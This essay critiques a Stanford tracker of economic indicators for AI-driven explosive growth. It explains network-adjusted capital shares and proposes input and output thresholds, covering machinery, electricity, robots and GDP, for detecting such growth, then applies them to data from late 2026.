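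Total factor productivity is the output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. Interest rates are an indicator because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford researchers found no decisive evidence of transformation.

Classifying an indicator starts with fitting a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually from 1997, and estimating how far the indicator tends to stray from the trend and for how long. A computer then generates many artificial histories with the same properties, refits the trend to each and simulates the years after 2019, which gives a range of values that could have occurred by chance. The evidence is mild if the indicator's actual average over the past year is at or above the 80th percentile of that range, and strong if it is at or above the 95th. An average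 at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence.

The simulated values are centred on the trend's level in 2010, not on the trend extended to today, so a series that continues its old trend can score higher than one that changes course. Suppose a share of income stood at 40% in 2010 and typically strays one percentage point from its trend. Ignoring some refinements, the 80th and 95th percentiles are about 40.8% and 41.6%. If the share kept rising 0.3 points a year, as it did before 2010, it reached 43% in 2020 and would have scored as strong evidence before ChatGPT existed. If it instead fell 0.3 points a year until 2019, then rose 0.4 points a year, it would be at 40.1% in 2026 and score as neutral.

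Something like this has happened in the results. According to the tracker's notes, both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that information equipment's share fell from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered, but this indicator scores only as mild.

The researchers chose this rule because they regard a persistent trend as evidence and want a falling series to recover its losses before it counts. The rule is defensible, since a capital share heading for 100% has to keep rising. But Nordhaus extrapolated much the same trend and got a date around 2100. Publishing a second score for each indicator, measured against the extended trend, would help. An indicator that scored high on both would be much more convincing.

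Counting the scores doesn't help much either. If the 12 indicators were independent and nothing had changed, six or more would reach the mild category about 2% of the time. But several overlap, and the treatment of trends makes high scores more likely. The score for the real interest rate also moved from neutral at launch to mild in July, although the description of the rate stayed the same.

### Can machines reproduce without workers?

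The network-adjusted capital share counts the labor at every stage of a product's supply chain. It is closer to the mechanism behind explosive growth than capital's share of all income, which can rise because of housing or faulty measurement.

Suppose each $1 of robots contains 30 cents of payments to capital, 20 cents of wages and 50 cents of chips. Each $1 of chips contains 60 cents of payments to capital, 20 cents of wages and 20 cents of robots that wear out. The network-adjusted shares *r* for robots and *c* for chips then satisfy

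*r* = 0.3 + 0.5*c*

*c* = 0.6 + 0.2*r*

which gives 67% for robots and 73% for chips. If the robot factory replaces its whole staff with machines at the same cost, its own wage bill is zero, but *r* rises only to 89% because people still work in the chip factory. It reaches 100% when the chip factory has no staff either. At that point the two industries can expand without hiring anyone.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production this completely would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research. How fast such an economy would grow depends on payback times, which the share doesn't measure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses payback times to estimate a doubling time of about a year.

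The Stanford researchers find the share in electronics flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Monopoly profits would raise these figures, so the lack of a rise is fairly good evidence that American industry isn't close to running without workers.

### A procedure

Ten of the tracker's 12 indicators depend on prices, and none counts chips, robots or machine tools. One could add physical evidence as follows.

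The first step is to define the question, for example whether world output has begun to grow 30% a year. National figures can only be supporting evidence for an answer to that question. Whether an AI system is dangerous or useful is a separate matter.

Combining indicators helps most when their errors have different causes. If two indicators each give a false alarm in one year out of 20, for unrelated reasons, both will do so in the same year only once in 400 years on average. If their false alarms share a cause, such as an error in the same estimate of Nvidia's sales, the second indicator adds almost nothing.

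Analysts should set the thresholds before looking at new data. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models how rapid AI adoption could cause a financial crisis, has a useful format for this, listing eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a result that would refute it. The data also need to suit the prediction. As early support for one prediction, the paper reports slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT.

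For the question about world output, reasonable thresholds would be two consecutive years in which machine tool output and the robot stock grow at least 40%, electricity use at least 10% and chain-weighted GDP at least 15%. The GDP threshold is 15% rather than 30% because early estimates might miss much of the growth. Only growth above the previous peak should count.

The thresholds cover both inputs and outputs because some errors affect only one side. Wasteful production can use a lot of steel and power without making much that people want, and a government can report false growth without any increase in power use. If the inputs and outputs point to different conclusions, the next step is to list the possible reasons and find an observation that would distinguish between them. Four kinds of mismatch seem most likely.

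### Computing soars alone

For decades, computing capacity has grown fast while the other indicators have changed little. One possible explanation is that companies have built more data centres than they can use, or that the chips are producing things of little value. Another possibility is that weak links, the tasks that AI does badly, are holding back output. Jones and Tonetti find that weak links make growth accelerate very slowly in a model fitted to American history. Or AI may be able to replace workers generally, but the AI workforce may still be too small relative to the human one to have a visible effect on GDP.

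Overbuilding would leave chips idle and push down their rental prices. The other explanations are harder to separate, but total spending on AI should help. As the price of AI falls, customers will spend more on it if it can replace many other things, and less if it has only a few uses, because they will soon have enough.

A rising share of spending isn't sufficient evidence, however. Nordhaus found that information technology's share of American consumers' spending rose in every period he examined, while its price fell, yet explosive growth didn't follow. To distinguish weak links from small scale, an observer would have to see whether AI keeps spreading to new tasks. If it does, employment should fall in one occupation after another while output keeps growing. If weak links are the problem, pay and spending should shift towards work that AI still can't do.

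GDP may also be missing some of the growth. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, which has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028. Researchers can check this explanation by adding the missing income back and recalculating growth.

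### Electricity rises too, but machinery doesn't

If computing and electricity use both grow fast while factories make no more machinery than before, the most likely cause is a boom in data centres. Electric cars, electric heating or a hot summer could also raise electricity use. The simplest check is to subtract the electricity used by data centres and vehicles from the total and see whether factories are using more.

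In Binder's model of the transition to an industrial explosion, machinery output doubles long before electricity output does. If electricity rises first, that is evidence that the economy has not begun to reproduce its own equipment. Electricity would rise first if AI transformed office work and research before factories. In that case, the companies using AI should be selling much more, or selling the same services at much lower prices.

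A single country's figures could mislead, because the country might import its machinery. Worldwide orders for machine tools would avoid this problem, and would probably rise before the machinery appeared in production figures.

### Everything physical rises, but GDP doesn't

This pattern is harder to produce than it sounds, because new machines count in GDP. If machinery output grew 40% while the rest of the economy stayed flat, GDP growth of 3% would imply that machinery made up only 7.5% of spending.

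The share of spending that goes to machinery is therefore the first thing to check. If the share is large and GDP is still flat, the deflator is probably wrong, and comparing the prices of similar machines from one year to the next should reveal the error. If the share is small because machines have become very cheap, the economy may resemble Trammell's examples, in which people have plenty of everything machines make and spend their money on goods whose supply grows slowly.

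A less favorable explanation is that factories are making things nobody wants, as happened in the Soviet Union. Signs of this would include unsold stock, or most of the output going to buyers who have to meet targets and aren't spending their own money. In Trammell's case, customers who are free to refuse the goods keep taking them, and their living standards rise.

### GDP rises alone

When reported growth reaches 30% but energy, machinery and construction barely grow, an observer should suspect the GDP figure first. The observer can check it against tax receipts and company revenues, which should also have grown if the growth is real.

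The measured growth could also come from errors in correcting for quality. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, finds that statisticians overstate growth in industries that use computers by about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of spending that goes to computer and electronic inputs. That error is large, but it couldn't create an explosion by itself, because turning 3% growth into 30% would require the average industry to devote 90% of its spending to such inputs. Linking the index annually when prices are collapsing could add more false growth, and recalculating it with quarterly links would show how much.

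Genuine growth with almost flat energy use is conceivable. Nordhaus argues that energy need not limit growth, because the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computation is only a small part of what people buy, so total energy use could stay almost flat only if spending shifted towards computation enough to be obvious from company revenues. For services, counts of patients treated or legal cases closed would help show whether people were getting more for their money.

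### Where the world stands in late 2026

The world as a whole fits the first pattern, in which only computing is soaring. Installed AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, while world electricity use grew about 3% in 2025 and the robot stock 9%. The International Monetary Fund expects world GDP to grow 3.1% in 2026. The procedure's GDP threshold is far from being met, as are all its physical thresholds for which there are current figures.

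The United States shows faint signs of the second pattern. Data centres accounted for about half of the 2% growth in its electricity use in 2025, and Stanford's reading for electricity generation is mild.

Demand for tokens has grown faster than the supply of chips, so overbuilding doesn't explain the computing boom well so far. The evidence on whether AI is replacing workers is mixed. Since ChatGPT's release, payroll data used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinking 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and growing 2.0% a year in the least exposed. But this age group made up only 7.4% of the workers in the sample, and one study attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work. Across all ages, employment has grown 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. We can't yet tell from these figures whether weak links are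 holding AI back or AI is still small.

On current estimates, the gains from AI that American statistics may miss are too small to hide explosive growth. Measured growth was 2.1% in 2025. Nvidia's missing income would add 0.3 points, and Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for quality-adjusted AI output would add another 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American users beyond what they pay for it. That is 0.6% of GDP, so it would add 0.6 points if all of it had appeared in a single year. Even if none of these additions overlapped, growth would be 7%, less than a quarter of the explosive rate.

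The annual figures for robots and world energy stop at 2025, so they can't rule out a change that began this autumn. The US Weekly Economic Index averaged about 3% in the 13 weeks to late November, which shows no sign of such a change, but the index could miss a boom in which machines replaced workers.
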